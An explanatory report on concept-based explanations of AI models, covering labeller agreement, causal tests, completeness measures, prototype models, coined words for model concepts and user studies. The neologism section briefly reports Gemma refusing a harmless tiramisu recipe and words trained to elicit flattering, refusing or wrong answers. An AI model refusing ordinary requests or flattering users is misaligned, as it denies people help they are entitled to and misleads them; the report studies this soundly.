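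Whether an email contains "time pressure" is also a judgement, though less obviously so. One labeller might mark any message with a deadline, while another might mark only messages that try to rush the recipient. The first would mark "Please reply by Friday" and the second would not. Someone reading the explanation may have a third meaning in mind, and can't tell from the concept's name which meaning the detector learned.

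Developers can look for this fault by having two people label the same examples without consulting each other. Simple agreement is misleading when a concept is rare, because two people who almost always answer "absent" will agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) / (1 − agreement by chance).

Raw agreement can sound much better than kappa, which corrects for chance. Suppose that two people each find time pressure in 30 of 100 emails and agree on 80 of the 100 (invented numbers). By chance alone, they would agree on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% of them. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

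A high kappa doesn't show that "attractive" is an objective concept, because labellers with similar backgrounds may share the same preferences. To check, the developer would also have to ask people of different ages and cultures, including some who will read the explanations.

It is often better to replace the word. "Time pressure" could become "gives a deadline" and "threatens a loss if the reader waits", both of which people can check against the text. These narrower concepts will miss an email that creates urgency through its tone alone. If such emails matter, the developer may have to keep the broad concept and show examples of what it covers. It is usually better to leave out "attractive" entirely.

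### Changing only the concept

A causal test changes one concept in the input, keeps everything else the same and runs the model again. Suppose a "striped chest" detector gives a photograph of a Savannah sparrow a score of 0.90. Removing the stripes lowers the score only to 0.85, but changing the bill and keeping the stripes lowers it to 0.30. The detector named for the stripes is therefore responding mostly to the bill.

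The second edit is essential because a lower score after removing the stripes wouldn't by itself show that the detector responds only to stripes. The masking experiment on the birds compared two regions for the same reason.

Correcting a concept score by hand can't replace this test, because the correction bypasses the detector. It would change the model's answer in the same way even if the detector had never responded to stripes.

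Researchers can also intervene inside a network. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) moves the activations along a concept vector, without changing the model's weights, and measures how the prediction changes. This avoids editing pictures, but the result still depends on what the vector represents. If a vector for "red" also encodes "triangle", moving along it changes both.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust internal interventions. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), by Makelov and colleagues, argues that replacing part of a model's activations can produce an "interpretability illusion", in which the intervention seems to support a wrong explanation. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, answer that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under that definition.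 They attribute the illusions that Makelov's team saw in practice to how the team trained and evaluated its method. It is safer for developers to check an internal result against edited inputs.

Testing a model with edited inputs has limits too. Removing stripes also changes the average colour of the chest, and a black patch creates a picture unlike any in the training data. Some concepts can't be changed alone. For example, nobody can make a face less "attractive" without changing something else about it. A clear result applies only to the kinds of pictures tested. A causal test also can't establish whether the reader and the labeller mean the same thing by a word, or whether the model ought to use the concept.

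### Showing examples next to the name

One way to reduce misunderstandings is to show readers what the detector treats as an example of the concept. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, build such examples into the model:

1. A segmentation model cuts the picture into parts and hides everything outside each part.
2. The model compares each part with a fixed set of learned prototypes and selects the closest.
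3. Each prototype comes with a list of concepts, such as "blond hair" and "wavy hair", which the part inherits.
4. The label predictor uses the resulting yes/no values to compute the answer.

Halfway through training, the method replaces each prototype with the most similar part of a real training picture, so that readers see something realistic. The model's definition of a concept is then a list of examples. For instance, the model detects "red" if some part of a picture is close enough to one of the prototypes marked "red".

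A reader can look through the prototypes for "brown hair" and see whether they all show brown hair. If one doesn't, the reader can correct its concepts or delete it, and the change affects every later prediction. Colamonaco and colleagues tested this by adding wrong labels to images of coloured handwritten digits. Some prototypes ended up with the wrong label, such as a picture of a 1 labelled "5". Deleting the faulty prototypes raised concept accuracy from 92.9% to 96.9%, and relabelling them raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%.

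The model lost little accuracy. On the birds, it detected concepts about as well as a standard bottleneck model (90.0% against 89.9%) and identified the species correctly almost as often. On the celebrity faces, concept accuracy fell from 81.3% to 78.5%.

The examples are most useful when each shows a small part of the image. For the birds, the researchers treated the whole photograph as one part, so a prototype for "grey tail" is a picture of an entire bird. A reader can confirm that the tail is grey but not that the model used the tail. Even with small parts, a neural network computes the similarity, and it may rate two patches of hair as similar for reasons that a person wouldn't notice. Adding prototypes improves accuracy but gives the reader more to check. The main experiments measured what the model did after corrections and didn't test whether lay readers could find the faulty prototypes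 themselves.

Examples would also help with terms like "time pressure". Readers would learn more about what the detector counts as time pressure from three emails that it flags and three that it doesn't than from a longer name. For "attractive", a page of prototypes would at least show whose faces the labellers preferred.

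## When everyday concepts are not enough

A concept list can have accurate names and well-chosen examples and still leave out much of what a model relies on. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a way to measure the gap. Completeness is how much of a model's accuracy the concept scores alone can recover, counted from the level of guessing:

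completeness = (best accuracy from the concept scores − accuracy of guessing) / (model's accuracy − accuracy of guessing).

In an invented example, a model tells two sparrow species apart 90% of the time, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. If the best prediction from the concept scores alone is right 70% of the time, completeness is (70 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 0.5, meaning the concepts recover half of the model's improvement over guessing.

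Yeh and colleagues find the figure for the concepts alone by training a small extra network to rebuild the activations of one layer from only the concept scores. The rest of the original model then computes its answer from the rebuilt activations. This measure overstates how much the concepts tell a reader, because the extra network has 500 hidden units and can combine the scores in ways that no reader could follow. It can also use hidden information in the scores. In the earlier example of leakage, "striped chest" scored 0.70 for one species and 0.95 for the other, although both have stripes. Completeness would be 1 if calculated from those scores, but 0 if calculated from the true values, which are "present" for every bird. The second result is closer to what a reader learns from the words "striped chest".

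A low completeness score can mislead too. Yeh and colleagues describe a model that answers "yes" when an odd number of its concepts are present. Each concept is present half the time, independently of the others. Someone who knows all but one of the concepts can only guess the answer, so completeness is 0. Adding the last concept raises it to 1, even though that concept matters no more than the rest. To divide the credit fairly, Yeh and colleagues use the Shapley value from game theory, which averages what each concept adds over every order in which the concepts could be added. With two concepts, each gets 0.5.

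Completeness also compares accuracy rather than individual answers. If the model and the concepts are each right about 90% of the photographs but wrong about different ones, completeness is 1, yet they disagree on 20% of the photographs. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, avoid this by measuring how far an output computed from the concepts is from the model's own output, right or wrong. For methods that rebuild a layer's activations from the concepts, they prove that

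completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error.

The reconstruction error is the typical distance between the original and rebuilt activations. The fidelity error is the typical change in the model's output when the rebuilt activations replace the originals, and L is the most that the output can change per unit of change in the activations. The completeness error is the error that remains when the concepts are used in the best possible way. If L is 3 and the reconstruction error is 0.1, the completeness error is at most 0.3. A developer can therefore set a limit on the completeness error without searching for the best predictor. Neither version measures whether people understand the concepts. Yeh and colleagues warn that if a set of concepts scores very high but makes no sense to people, the network may be using other concepts that are hard to explain.

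### What a tidy list suggests

In the sparrow example, the model names the right species for 90 of 100 photographs, but the concepts alone give the right answer for only 70. So for at least 20 photographs, the model is right even though its concepts alone point to the wrong species. In those cases it used something that isn't on the concept list, perhaps the bill or the field behind the bird. The explanation still looks the same as for any other photograph: "striped chest, detected; white throat, detected; Savannah."

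A lay reader who checks for the stripes and the throat and finds both may well conclude that the species is right too, even though she has checked none of the evidence the model used to identify it. She may also assume that the model would have given a different answer for a bird without stripes, which could be false because the model relied on other evidence.

A list of concept contributions can look more convincing than it should because the numbers add up. Kůr and colleagues show that if the step from concepts to output is a weighted sum plus a constant, three common ways of calculating each concept's contribution agree, and the contributions add up exactly to the output rebuilt from the concepts. That rebuilt output can differ from the original model's output. For instance, contributions of +2 and +1 might give a rebuilt score of 3 when the model's real score was 8. A reader who checked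 the addition would find it correct and have no reason to suspect that 5 points were missing.

### Detecting a missing concept

Some programs can recognise that the user's concepts aren't enough. Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap*, built one for models that plan a series of actions. The user lists concepts and proposes an alternative to the model's plan, and the program explains why the alternative is worse. One of their examples is the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the character has to jump over a skull to reach a key. A user might ask why it doesn't simply walk left. The program searches for the reason as follows:

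1. It lists every concept that was absent when the action failed, such as "no skull on the left" or "holding the key". Any of these could be a condition for moving left.
2. It tries the action in other situations, close to those in the two plans.
3. Whenever the action works although a candidate is absent, it strikes that candidate out. If the character can move left without the key, the key isn't a condition.
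4. If a candidate survives, the program gives it as the reason. If none survives, it reports that the concept list is incomplete.

A user who had never mentioned skulls would then get a warning instead of a false reason. If the alternative would work but costs more than the model's plan, the program looks for a statement such as "attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500", which the user can compare with the plan's total cost of 20. If no combination of the user's concepts shows that the alternative is more expensive, the program gives the same warning.

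Concept detectors make mistakes, so the full version keeps a probability for each candidate and drops a candidate only when its probability falls below a threshold, not after a single contradiction. The probability rises fastest for rare concepts, because they are less likely to be present by chance when the action works. Suppose a candidate starts at 50% and was present all five times that the action worked. If the concept is present in half of all situations, the probability rises to 97%. If it is present in 95% of situations, the probability rises only to 56%. (Both figures ignore detector errors.) In one of the Montezuma tests, the right explanation involved a very common concept and ended with a confidence of only 0.51. The program still chose it, because it had eliminated all the others.

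The warning appears only when no reason can be found. If the true condition is missing from the list but another concept always accompanies it in the sampled situations, that concept is kept and the user gets a plausible but wrong answer. The main experiments provide little evidence of how often this happens, because the list always contained the right concept. That is mildly encouraging, since the concepts for two versions of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, came from students who had just played the game. Six students named 25 concepts for one version, and seven named 38 for the other.

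Sreedharan and colleagues also tested the explanations on graduate students. In 19 of 20 responses, participants found it more useful to learn which condition was missing than just which action had failed. For costs, 16 of 20 preferred an explanation with concepts to a list of what each step cost. Asked to rate the completeness of their preferred explanation from 1 to 5, they gave averages of 3.47 and 3.21.

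Another group played a version of Sokoban in which the player had to turn on a switch before pushing the box. Whenever players tried something impossible, they saw an explanation and had to start again. The 23 people who saw concept explanations finished in 44 seconds and 36 steps on average, while the 25 who saw heatmaps took 134 seconds and 53 steps. The heatmap group probably did worse because the heatmaps always highlighted the switch but didn't explain what it had to do with pushing. The result shows that a correct, sufficient concept can teach a rule quickly, but we can't infer from it how people react to a concept that is only part of the reason, or to a warning that the list is incomplete.

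### An unnamed remainder

A developer who knows that something is missing, but not what, can show it as an unnamed remainder:

remainder = model's score − baseline − sum of the named contributions.

In the example with a real score of 8 and contributions that add up to 3, the remainder is 5 if the baseline is zero. Kůr and colleagues define the attribution error as the typical size of this remainder over many inputs. But a remainder that is small on average can be large for one photograph, so the reader needs the remainder for the photograph she is looking at.

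She can use the figure to decide whether checking is worthwhile. Suppose a positive score means "Savannah". If she found that both named concepts were wrong and switched them off, the score would fall from 8 to 5 and the answer would still be Savannah, so no correction she can make will change it. If the remainder were −2 instead of 5, the total would be 1, and removing the larger contribution alone would change the answer.

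She can't check the remainder itself, because she doesn't know what it is. She can't look for it in the photograph, switch it off if it is wrong, or object that it has nothing to do with sparrows. This may not matter much in a bird app. But in a model that decides on loans, the remainder might be mostly the applicant's neighbourhood, which the applicant would want to dispute if she knew. The defence of leakage described earlier rests on the real gain in accuracy from unnamed information, but the people affected by the decision can't question that information.

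### Teaching readers the missing concept

Readers can also narrow the gap by learning new concepts. The most ambitious attempt to teach them some involved AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself. Earlier researchers had found traces of familiar ideas, such as king safety, in chess programs. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025; first reported in 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas that people didn't have. Their method searches the program's internal representations for concepts that are new and teachable, without requiring anyone to specify them beforehand.

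The researchers taught the concepts to four grandmasters, each of whom had won some kind of world championship title. The players first solved chess positions unaided, then studied AlphaZero's play in positions that illustrated the concepts, and finally solved new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better at the end than at the start. They learned from examples, so nobody had to put the concepts into words.

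The study had only four players, and some of their improvement could have come from practice with this kind of puzzle. They were also about as well prepared as any learner could be. A beginner would probably learn little from the same positions, so the study is weak evidence that lay users can learn machine concepts. Chess also has an advantage over most fields, because a player who doubts a new idea can try it and see whether it wins games.

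Mirhaji (2026), in the master's thesis *Human Teachable Concept Highlighter for Post-hoc Visual Explanations*, has real beginners in mind. They are citizen scientists, volunteers who learn to identify pollinating insects from photographs. Sreedharan supervised the thesis, but where his earlier program started from the user's concepts, this one starts from an expert's. The two features are body hair for bees and a pinched waist for wasps. The words are simple enough, but a beginner may not know where on the insect to look, so the method marks the place:

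1. A network classifies the photograph as a bee or a wasp, which determines the feature to look for.
2. The program cuts the picture of the insect into overlapping rectangles, or into parts that a segmentation model outlines.
3. It compares the network's activations for each piece with a concept activation vector for the feature. To train each vector, the expert marked one region with the feature and one without it in 200 photographs.
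4. It highlights the pieces that match best.

Mirhaji tested the highlights without learners, by comparing them with regions that the expert had marked on 120 test photographs. The score was the area covered by both the highlight and the expert's region, divided by the total area they covered. The best single rectangle scored 0.275 on average and a heatmap scored 0.155. Two regions of equal size with a score of 0.275 share about 43% of their area, so the highlights were better than the heatmap's but still often marked the wrong spot.

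Mirhaji also deliberately separates the explanation from the network's decision, so the highlight would still mark a bee's hair even if the network recognised bees by the flowers they sit on. A volunteer could learn to identify insects from these highlights without getting a more complete explanation of the network. What she learned would also be limited, because the photographs covered only bee species with visible hair and wasp species with a pinched waist.

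### New words for what a model has learned

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people need new words for concepts that models have and people lack. They say a new word would be shorter than a description and could combine with ordinary language. Because it would be unfamiliar, it would also help people avoid the common mistake of assuming that a model's concept matches their own. For example, researchers called a neuron that responded to positive and negative opinions the "sentiment neuron", which makes it easy to assume that the network's idea of sentiment is the same as ours.

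Their method adds one word to a language model's vocabulary. The model stores each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers put the new word into requests, pair each request with a preferred answer and a rejected one, and adjust the word's embedding until the preferred answers become more likely. The rest of the model stays fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

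They tried this with Gemma, a small model from Google, in three experiments:

- **Length.** Gemma never met the length requirements in the test, such as 600 to 1,000 words. When a new word replaced "ensure" in the request, many more answers did.
- **Variety.** Gemma had to find a secret number from 1 to 9 by repeated guessing. Random guesses would succeed 69% of the time within ten tries. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 tries gave it only about a 20% chance. A new word trained on varied answers raised this considerably.
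- **Quality.** The researchers had Gemma score its own answers, then trained a word on the difference between its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. Requests for answers that were "extremely" this word scored 3.8 out of 5 on average, and requests for "extremely not" scored 3.2. When asked for the opposite of the word, Gemma refused to give a recipe for tiramisu.

Two of the three experiments give the model a human idea, and only the quality experiment takes a concept from the model to people. The quality word explains little by itself. Someone has to read the answers it produces to discover that Gemma rates effusive recipes highly and refusals poorly, and can then explain this in plain English.

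Hewitt and colleagues expect models' concepts to move further from human ones as the models improve, because a system that is better than people at something must do things that people don't yet know how to do. They accept that longer descriptions in existing words may be able to cover any new concept, but they consider this too cumbersome. Without the word "house", people would have to describe one every time and could never form "houseboat".

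A follow-up from the same group, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), bears on this second objection. The researchers trained new words for seven kinds of answer, then asked the model what each word meant. To test its replies, they replaced the new word in the request with the description or a one-word synonym. The table shows how far each wording moved the answers from Gemma's usual behaviour (0%) to that of the training examples (100%).

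| Kind of answer | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Long descriptions in ordinary English did nearly as well as the new words, which supports the objection. But people already had all seven concepts, so the experiment can't show whether a description would work for a concept they lack.

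Another problem with the synonyms is that a model can choose an everyday word and give it a meaning that people do not share. Gemma suggested "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked it for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median length from 37 sentences to 4 in Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, because it works on models but no person would guess its meaning. A lay reader who saw "lack" in a model's account of itself would recognise the word and misunderstand it.

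### Keeping to the reader's words or adding to them

Sreedharan and colleagues think the system should explain itself in the user's own vocabulary, while Hewitt and colleagues want people to expand their vocabulary. They disagree partly about who the explanation is for. Hewitt and colleagues wrote *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* mainly for researchers, who study the same model for months. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, which Sreedharan co-wrote, compares an AI system to a physician who explains a diagnosis more technically to her colleagues than to her patient.

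Whether an unfamiliar word is worth learning depends largely on how often the reader will use it. If learning what a wingbar is takes ten minutes and saves 20 seconds on each explanation, the reader recovers that time after 30 birds. A regular birder will see that many in a few outings, but someone who identifies one bird a year would need 30 years. A person who applies for a single loan would never recover the time spent learning a lending term. Familiar words are therefore usually better for occasional users.

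High stakes strengthen the case for using everyday concepts with the person affected by a decision. A rejected loan applicant needs reasons she can dispute now, and a term coined for a pattern inside the lender's model gives her nothing to dispute. But familiar words don't help much if they account for only half of what the model does, and she should at least be told how much the explanation leaves out. Unlike her, the lender's staff use the model every day and have time to learn what the rest consists of. If they can't find out, that is a reason not to let the model decide.

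The case for teaching people new concepts is strongest where they can test those concepts independently, as chess grandmasters can by playing. Doctors have fewer quick tests. If a network's "new sign" of melanoma turned out to be the ruler in the photograph, a doctor who had learned the sign would have learned the network's mistake. Developers should therefore confirm that a concept is sound before teaching it to anyone who will act on it. The risk is lower for a hobby birder, who will see the same species again, can look up a wingbar in a field guide, and does little harm if she makes a mistake.

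## Whether concept explanations help lay people decide

A reader can recognise every concept in an explanation and still decide no better than she would have without it. To find out whether concepts help, researchers have to compare at least four situations:

- People decide without any AI.
- People see only the model's answer.
- People see the answer and the concepts that the model detected.
- People see the answer and the concepts, and can correct the concepts.

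People who see an AI's answer with an explanation may do better than people with no AI because of the answer alone. The explanation has helped only if they also do better than people who saw the same answer without it. The model's accuracy is another important comparison, because anyone can match it by copying the model's answers.

Many studies don't measure whether concept explanations help lay people decide. Ramaswamy and colleagues' participants, for example, used concepts to predict the model's answer, which a person can do well without noticing that the answer is wrong.

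### Emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues compared all four situations in two experiments. In the first, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the second, 342 people distinguished Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows, using the small bottleneck model described at the start of this report. Each person saw ten items and never learned which of their answers were right. The model was right about eight of the ten, so someone who copied it every time would have scored 80%.

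Each model had six concepts, three for each answer. For the emails, "problem alert", "time pressure" and "attachment interaction" pointed to fraud, while "update notification", "operational tone" and "reply request" pointed to a legitimate message. Each concept had a box that was blue if the model had detected the concept and grey if it hadn't. The table shows how often people gave the right answer.

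| What people saw | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and correctable concepts | 83% | 83% |

With the emails, all three groups with AI did significantly better than the group without it, but they didn't differ significantly from one another. With the sparrows, only the two groups with concepts did significantly better than the group without AI. Neither concept group did significantly better than the answer-only group, though, and gaps of three or four percentage points could be due to chance, so the concepts may not have helped more than the answer alone. The best groups also scored only about three points more than they would have by copying the model's answers.

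The researchers excluded 209 of the 551 participants in the sparrow experiment, mostly for failing attention checks. Of the 196 who failed a check, 130 were in the group without AI. Those who remained in that group may have been unusually attentive, in which case the AI helped more than the table shows. The results stayed the same when the researchers analysed only the first 400 people, whom they had assigned to the groups entirely at random.

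### Catching the model's mistakes

If everyday concepts help because readers can check them, the benefit should be largest when the model is wrong.

There is some evidence of this with the emails. On the emails that the model got wrong, people with fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.047, against the usual threshold of 0.05). People who could correct the concepts saw the same boxes but did not do significantly better than the answer-only group. People without AI did about as well on these emails as people with fixed concepts, according to the researchers' statistical model. The concepts may therefore have kept people from accepting wrong answers they wouldn't have given on their own. Only two emails in ten were of this kind, so a 13-point gain on them adds less than three points to the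 overall score.

The sparrow results fit the argument less well. When the model was right, people were right 74% of the time without AI, 85% with the answer only, 90% with fixed concepts and 89% with correctable ones. When the model was wrong, people with correctable concepts were right 60% of the time. For the other groups, the overall averages imply roughly 70% without AI, 55% with the answer only and 50% with fixed concepts. None of the differences between groups on these photographs was significant, but there is no sign that a fixed list of visible features helped people notice a wrong species. Any improvement came from people accepting more of the model's correct answers.

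Participants saw wrong answers for only six emails and four photographs, so a few unusual items could have produced either pattern.

### Who used the corrections

People were told to correct any concept they disagreed with, even if they accepted the model's answer. About a third never did (36% with the emails and 35% with the sparrows).

The others mostly changed concepts that had been wrongly detected. Taken together, the people who could make corrections changed 22% of the wrongly detected email concepts and 9% of the correctly detected ones. For the sparrows, they changed 33% and 5%. They therefore left at least two thirds of the detection errors uncorrected. Even the sparrow participants who made some corrections left about half of the errors.

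People who could correct the concepts were significantly more accurate than people who saw only the answer, but only with the sparrows, and only after Bogani and colleagues excluded the 35% who never used the corrections. The remaining people were 86% accurate, compared with 79% for the answer-only group (p = 0.049). Some of that advantage may come from the exclusion, because people who bother to click on boxes may also look more carefully at birds, and the answer-only group still included its less careful members.

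Bogani and colleagues reply that this kind of self-selection is unlikely to explain the whole result, because leaving out the same kind of people in the email experiment didn't bring a comparable improvement. But their supplementary tables show that the exclusion improved the result in both experiments, which weakens this reply. In the sparrow experiment, correctable concepts multiplied the odds of a right answer, compared with having no AI, by 1.98 for all participants and by 2.69 after the exclusion, a 36% increase. In the email experiment, the figure rose from 1.65 to 2.04, a 24% increase. One would expect improvements in both experiments if the exclusion removed less attentive people.

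Comparing different photographs seen by the same people gives better evidence. Among the sparrow participants who made corrections, the odds of a right answer were 2.89 times as high on photographs where they changed a concept as on those where they didn't. The analysis accounted for some people being more accurate and some photographs being easier, but it couldn't account for a person's attention varying from one photograph to the next. With the emails, corrections brought no benefit. People were right 82% of the time when they changed something and 83% when they didn't.

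The 86% also doesn't show that corrections help people catch mistakes. People who used corrections scored significantly higher than the answer-only group only on photographs that the model got right (91% against 85%). On those it got wrong, they scored 65% against roughly 55%, but there were too few of these photographs for the difference to be significant.

### Trust after seeing the concepts

A list of concepts might make people trust a model more because the list seems to give reasons, or less because it lets them see the model's errors. Bogani and colleagues measured trust with eight statements and found no significant overall difference in trust between the groups that had AI in either experiment.

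After the researchers excluded people who never made corrections, the groups differed on one statement, that the system could do the task better than a novice. People with correctable concepts agreed with it less than people who saw only the answer. On a scale from 1 to 7, their median ratings were 3.5 against 4 for the emails and 4 against 5 for the sparrows. Bogani and colleagues suggest that using the concepts may have undermined trust in the model. But the statement was true on average, since the model was right on 80% of the items, while people without AI were right on 76% of the emails and 73% of the sparrows.

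Wrong concepts may also lead people to reject right answers. When the sparrow model gave the right species, people who could not correct the boxes seemed less likely to accept its answer if more of the boxes were wrong. People who could correct them did not show this pattern, and the difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.042). However, the decline among people who could not correct the boxes was not significant on its own, and no photograph had more than two wrong boxes.

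Concepts can also make people more confident without making that confidence more justified. In the sparrow task, people who saw concepts they could correct were more confident than people with no AI, but not significantly more confident than people who saw only the AI's answer. In the email task, confidence was about the same in all four groups.

### Advice at the card table

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested concept explanations on 104 lay people, mostly university staff and students, who played blackjack. They decided whether to take another card, stop or surrender, and a model suggested a move. Its concepts were facts about the cards, such as the player's total and the dealer's first card. Half the players had a model that chose the best move for 98.9% of test hands. The other half had one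 that did so for 81.3%, because the researchers had trained it on cards with differently drawn aces and sevens.

Each half had four groups of 13 people. One group saw only the suggested move, and another also saw the concepts. A third group could change the concept scores with sliders, and the fourth had sliders and heatmaps. The table shows how often players in the groups without heatmaps chose the best move.

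| What players saw | Better model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Move and fixed concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Move and sliders, not used | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Move and sliders, used | 83.8% | 84.3% |

Players with fixed concepts did significantly better than those who saw only the move (p = 0.042, in a one-sided test for improvement). Players who made corrections did not do significantly better than those who didn't. Only 23 of the 52 people with sliders ever used them, so the last two rows split groups that were already small.

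With the better model, players would have done best by copying every move. Those who saw concepts agreed with the model more often than those who saw only the move (84.5% against 79.8%), and they also played better. The concepts may have helped by making players more willing to follow good advice. That is a benefit, but following advice is different from checking it, and the same willingness would be harmful with a bad model. With the weaker model, players with fixed concepts scored 81.4%, almost exactly what the model achieved on its own.

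Furby and colleagues treat agreement with the model as a sign of trust. Players agreed with it 86.7% of the time when they made corrections and 77.1% of the time when they made none. The players' accuracy improved only with the weaker model, so the researchers conclude that corrections can lead to misplaced trust.

The agreement figure is hard to interpret, though, because a player counted as agreeing if her move matched any answer the model gave, before or after she moved the sliders. A player who wanted another card could adjust the sliders until the model suggested one, and this would count as trust in the model. Agreement with the model's first answer was almost the same whether or not players made corrections (76.7% and 77.1%).

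### A second opinion for doctors

The same researchers asked 12 clinicians with dermatology expertise to tell melanomas from a harmless kind of growth in ten photographs each. All of them saw the model's answer and 22 clinical concepts that they could correct. The study had no comparison group that saw only the answer or worked without AI, so it can't show whether the concepts helped.

The model was right about 70% of the photographs. When the clinicians changed no concepts, they agreed with it 82% of the time, and when they changed at least one, they agreed with its first answer 66% of the time. Furby and colleagues interpret the 82% as too much trust, because it is higher than the model's accuracy. But the clinicians may have left the concepts alone mainly when the model was right, in which case frequent agreement was sensible. Their own accuracy was about 78% whether or not they made corrections.

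The clinicians' corrections made the concept scores more accurate, but not the model's answers. Furby and colleagues suggest that the model relies on different concepts from the ones people use. Leakage could have the same effect, but the study didn't test for it.

### Learning from a model's reasons

People may also want an explanation so they can do the task themselves later. *State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023) tested whether explanations help with this, using two games. Beginners played three scored games, watched an expert program play, and then played three more games without help. In Connect 4, where players drop tokens into columns and try to get four in a row, an explanation might be that column 4 is a good move because it controls the centre and makes three in a row.

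The 75 Connect 4 players were in five groups of 15. Two groups saw concept explanations. Experts wrote the explanations for one group, whose average score rose by 0.26. A trained model that sometimes picked the wrong explanation chose them for the other, whose average score rose by 0.22. Of the remaining three groups, one saw no explanation, one saw only the recommended move, and one saw the move with numbers showing how good each option was. Their average scores fell slightly. The group with explanations chosen by the model improved significantly more than each of these three.

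However, the scoring favoured the concept groups, because players earned points for applying the ideas that the explanations taught: blocking an opponent's win, making three in a row and playing in the centre. The result shows that people learned to apply these concepts, but not how many more games they won.

In the second game, players fired engines to land a spacecraft. Complete explanations listed up to six concepts for each action, including position, speed, tilt and fuel. People who saw them improved no more than people who saw no explanation. A shorter version left out concepts that didn't matter at that moment and combined repeated actions into one instruction, such as alternating the left and right engines for four steps to reduce the tilt. People who saw this version improved significantly more than those who saw complete explanations. Both versions used simple words, so for a fast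 task, choosing what to leave out may matter as much as choosing familiar words. Each group had only 15 people, though, and the researchers took the concepts from the game's existing scoring formula.

### Feeling informed

In both of Das and colleagues' experiments, people in every group generally believed that watching the expert had improved their play, even if their group's scores had not risen or they had received no explanation. People who had seen only the recommended moves also tended to say that the expert's reasoning had helped them understand the game.

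Furby and colleagues found something similar when they asked blackjack players how far they agreed with ten statements about the explanations. They scored each player by dividing the total of their answers by the highest possible total. Players who saw only the better model's suggested moves had never seen the explanations they were rating, but their average score was 0.74, the same as some groups that had both concepts and sliders.

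Earlier researchers had described two versions of this problem. In 2019, Eiband and colleagues reported that "placebic" explanations, which look like reasons but contain no information, could lead people to trust a system about as much as real explanations did. In 2021, Chromik and colleagues studied the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. They reported that people without technical training felt they understood a model less well after being tested on it.

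Some more recent studies test related questions, but they don't repeat these experiments directly. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) compared rules, pictures and ordinary language as explanations for a program that suggests which settings to try next. All three raised people's reported trust in the program, which may be justified if the program is reliable. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers from language models that look up documents before they reply. One answer in each pair was objectively better, but participants didn't always trust it more.

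Ratings also don't show whether people over-rely on a model, which means accepting its answer when it is wrong. To find that out, researchers have to look at what people do with wrong answers. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) measured how often people relied on a model that came with counterfactual explanations, which describe how the input would have to change to get a different answer. Explanations that gave a range of values increased reliance, but only when people could see all the information about a case. When the researchers hid important information, people relied on the model in most cases, with or without an explanation.

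A lay reader with an incomplete concept list is in a similar position. If she can't see what the model used, she may accept its answer because she has little else to go on rather than because the explanation convinced her, and better wording wouldn't solve that.

### What the two tasks can't separate

Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept explanations are most likely to help when people are unsure of the answer, the concepts are clear, and people are willing to use the corrections. The evidence that clear concepts help comes from comparing the sparrow concepts, such as "striped chest", with the email concepts, such as "operational tone", which seem harder to judge. Two of the researchers independently judged which concepts were present in the test items, and agreed on 90% of the judgements for the sparrows and 74% for the emails. Participants were also better at finding the model's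 errors among the sparrow concepts.

But the tasks also differed in familiarity. Most people have dealt with suspicious emails, while few can tell two similar sparrows apart. Someone who already feels sure about an email has less reason to look at the boxes, however clear they are. Either difference could explain why corrections seemed more useful with the sparrows.

Corrections could also improve the sparrow model's answers more than the email model's. Given the true concepts, the sparrow model's label predictor was right about every test photograph, compared with 81.4% when it used the detected ones. The email model's accuracy was about 93% with the true concepts and 92.3% with the detected ones, so even a person who corrected every concept perfectly would hardly have improved its answers. This alone might explain why corrections didn't help with the emails, regardless of how clear the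 concepts were.

Before they started, people in the concept groups also read what each concept meant and which answer it suggested. For the sparrows, they saw pictures showing where on the bird to look. The other groups saw example photographs of both species but no list of features. For someone who has never identified a sparrow, reading that a striped chest suggests a Savannah is useful even without a model. Some or all of the concept groups' advantage over the answer-only group could come from this list. Testing a group that received the list but saw no boxes would show how much.

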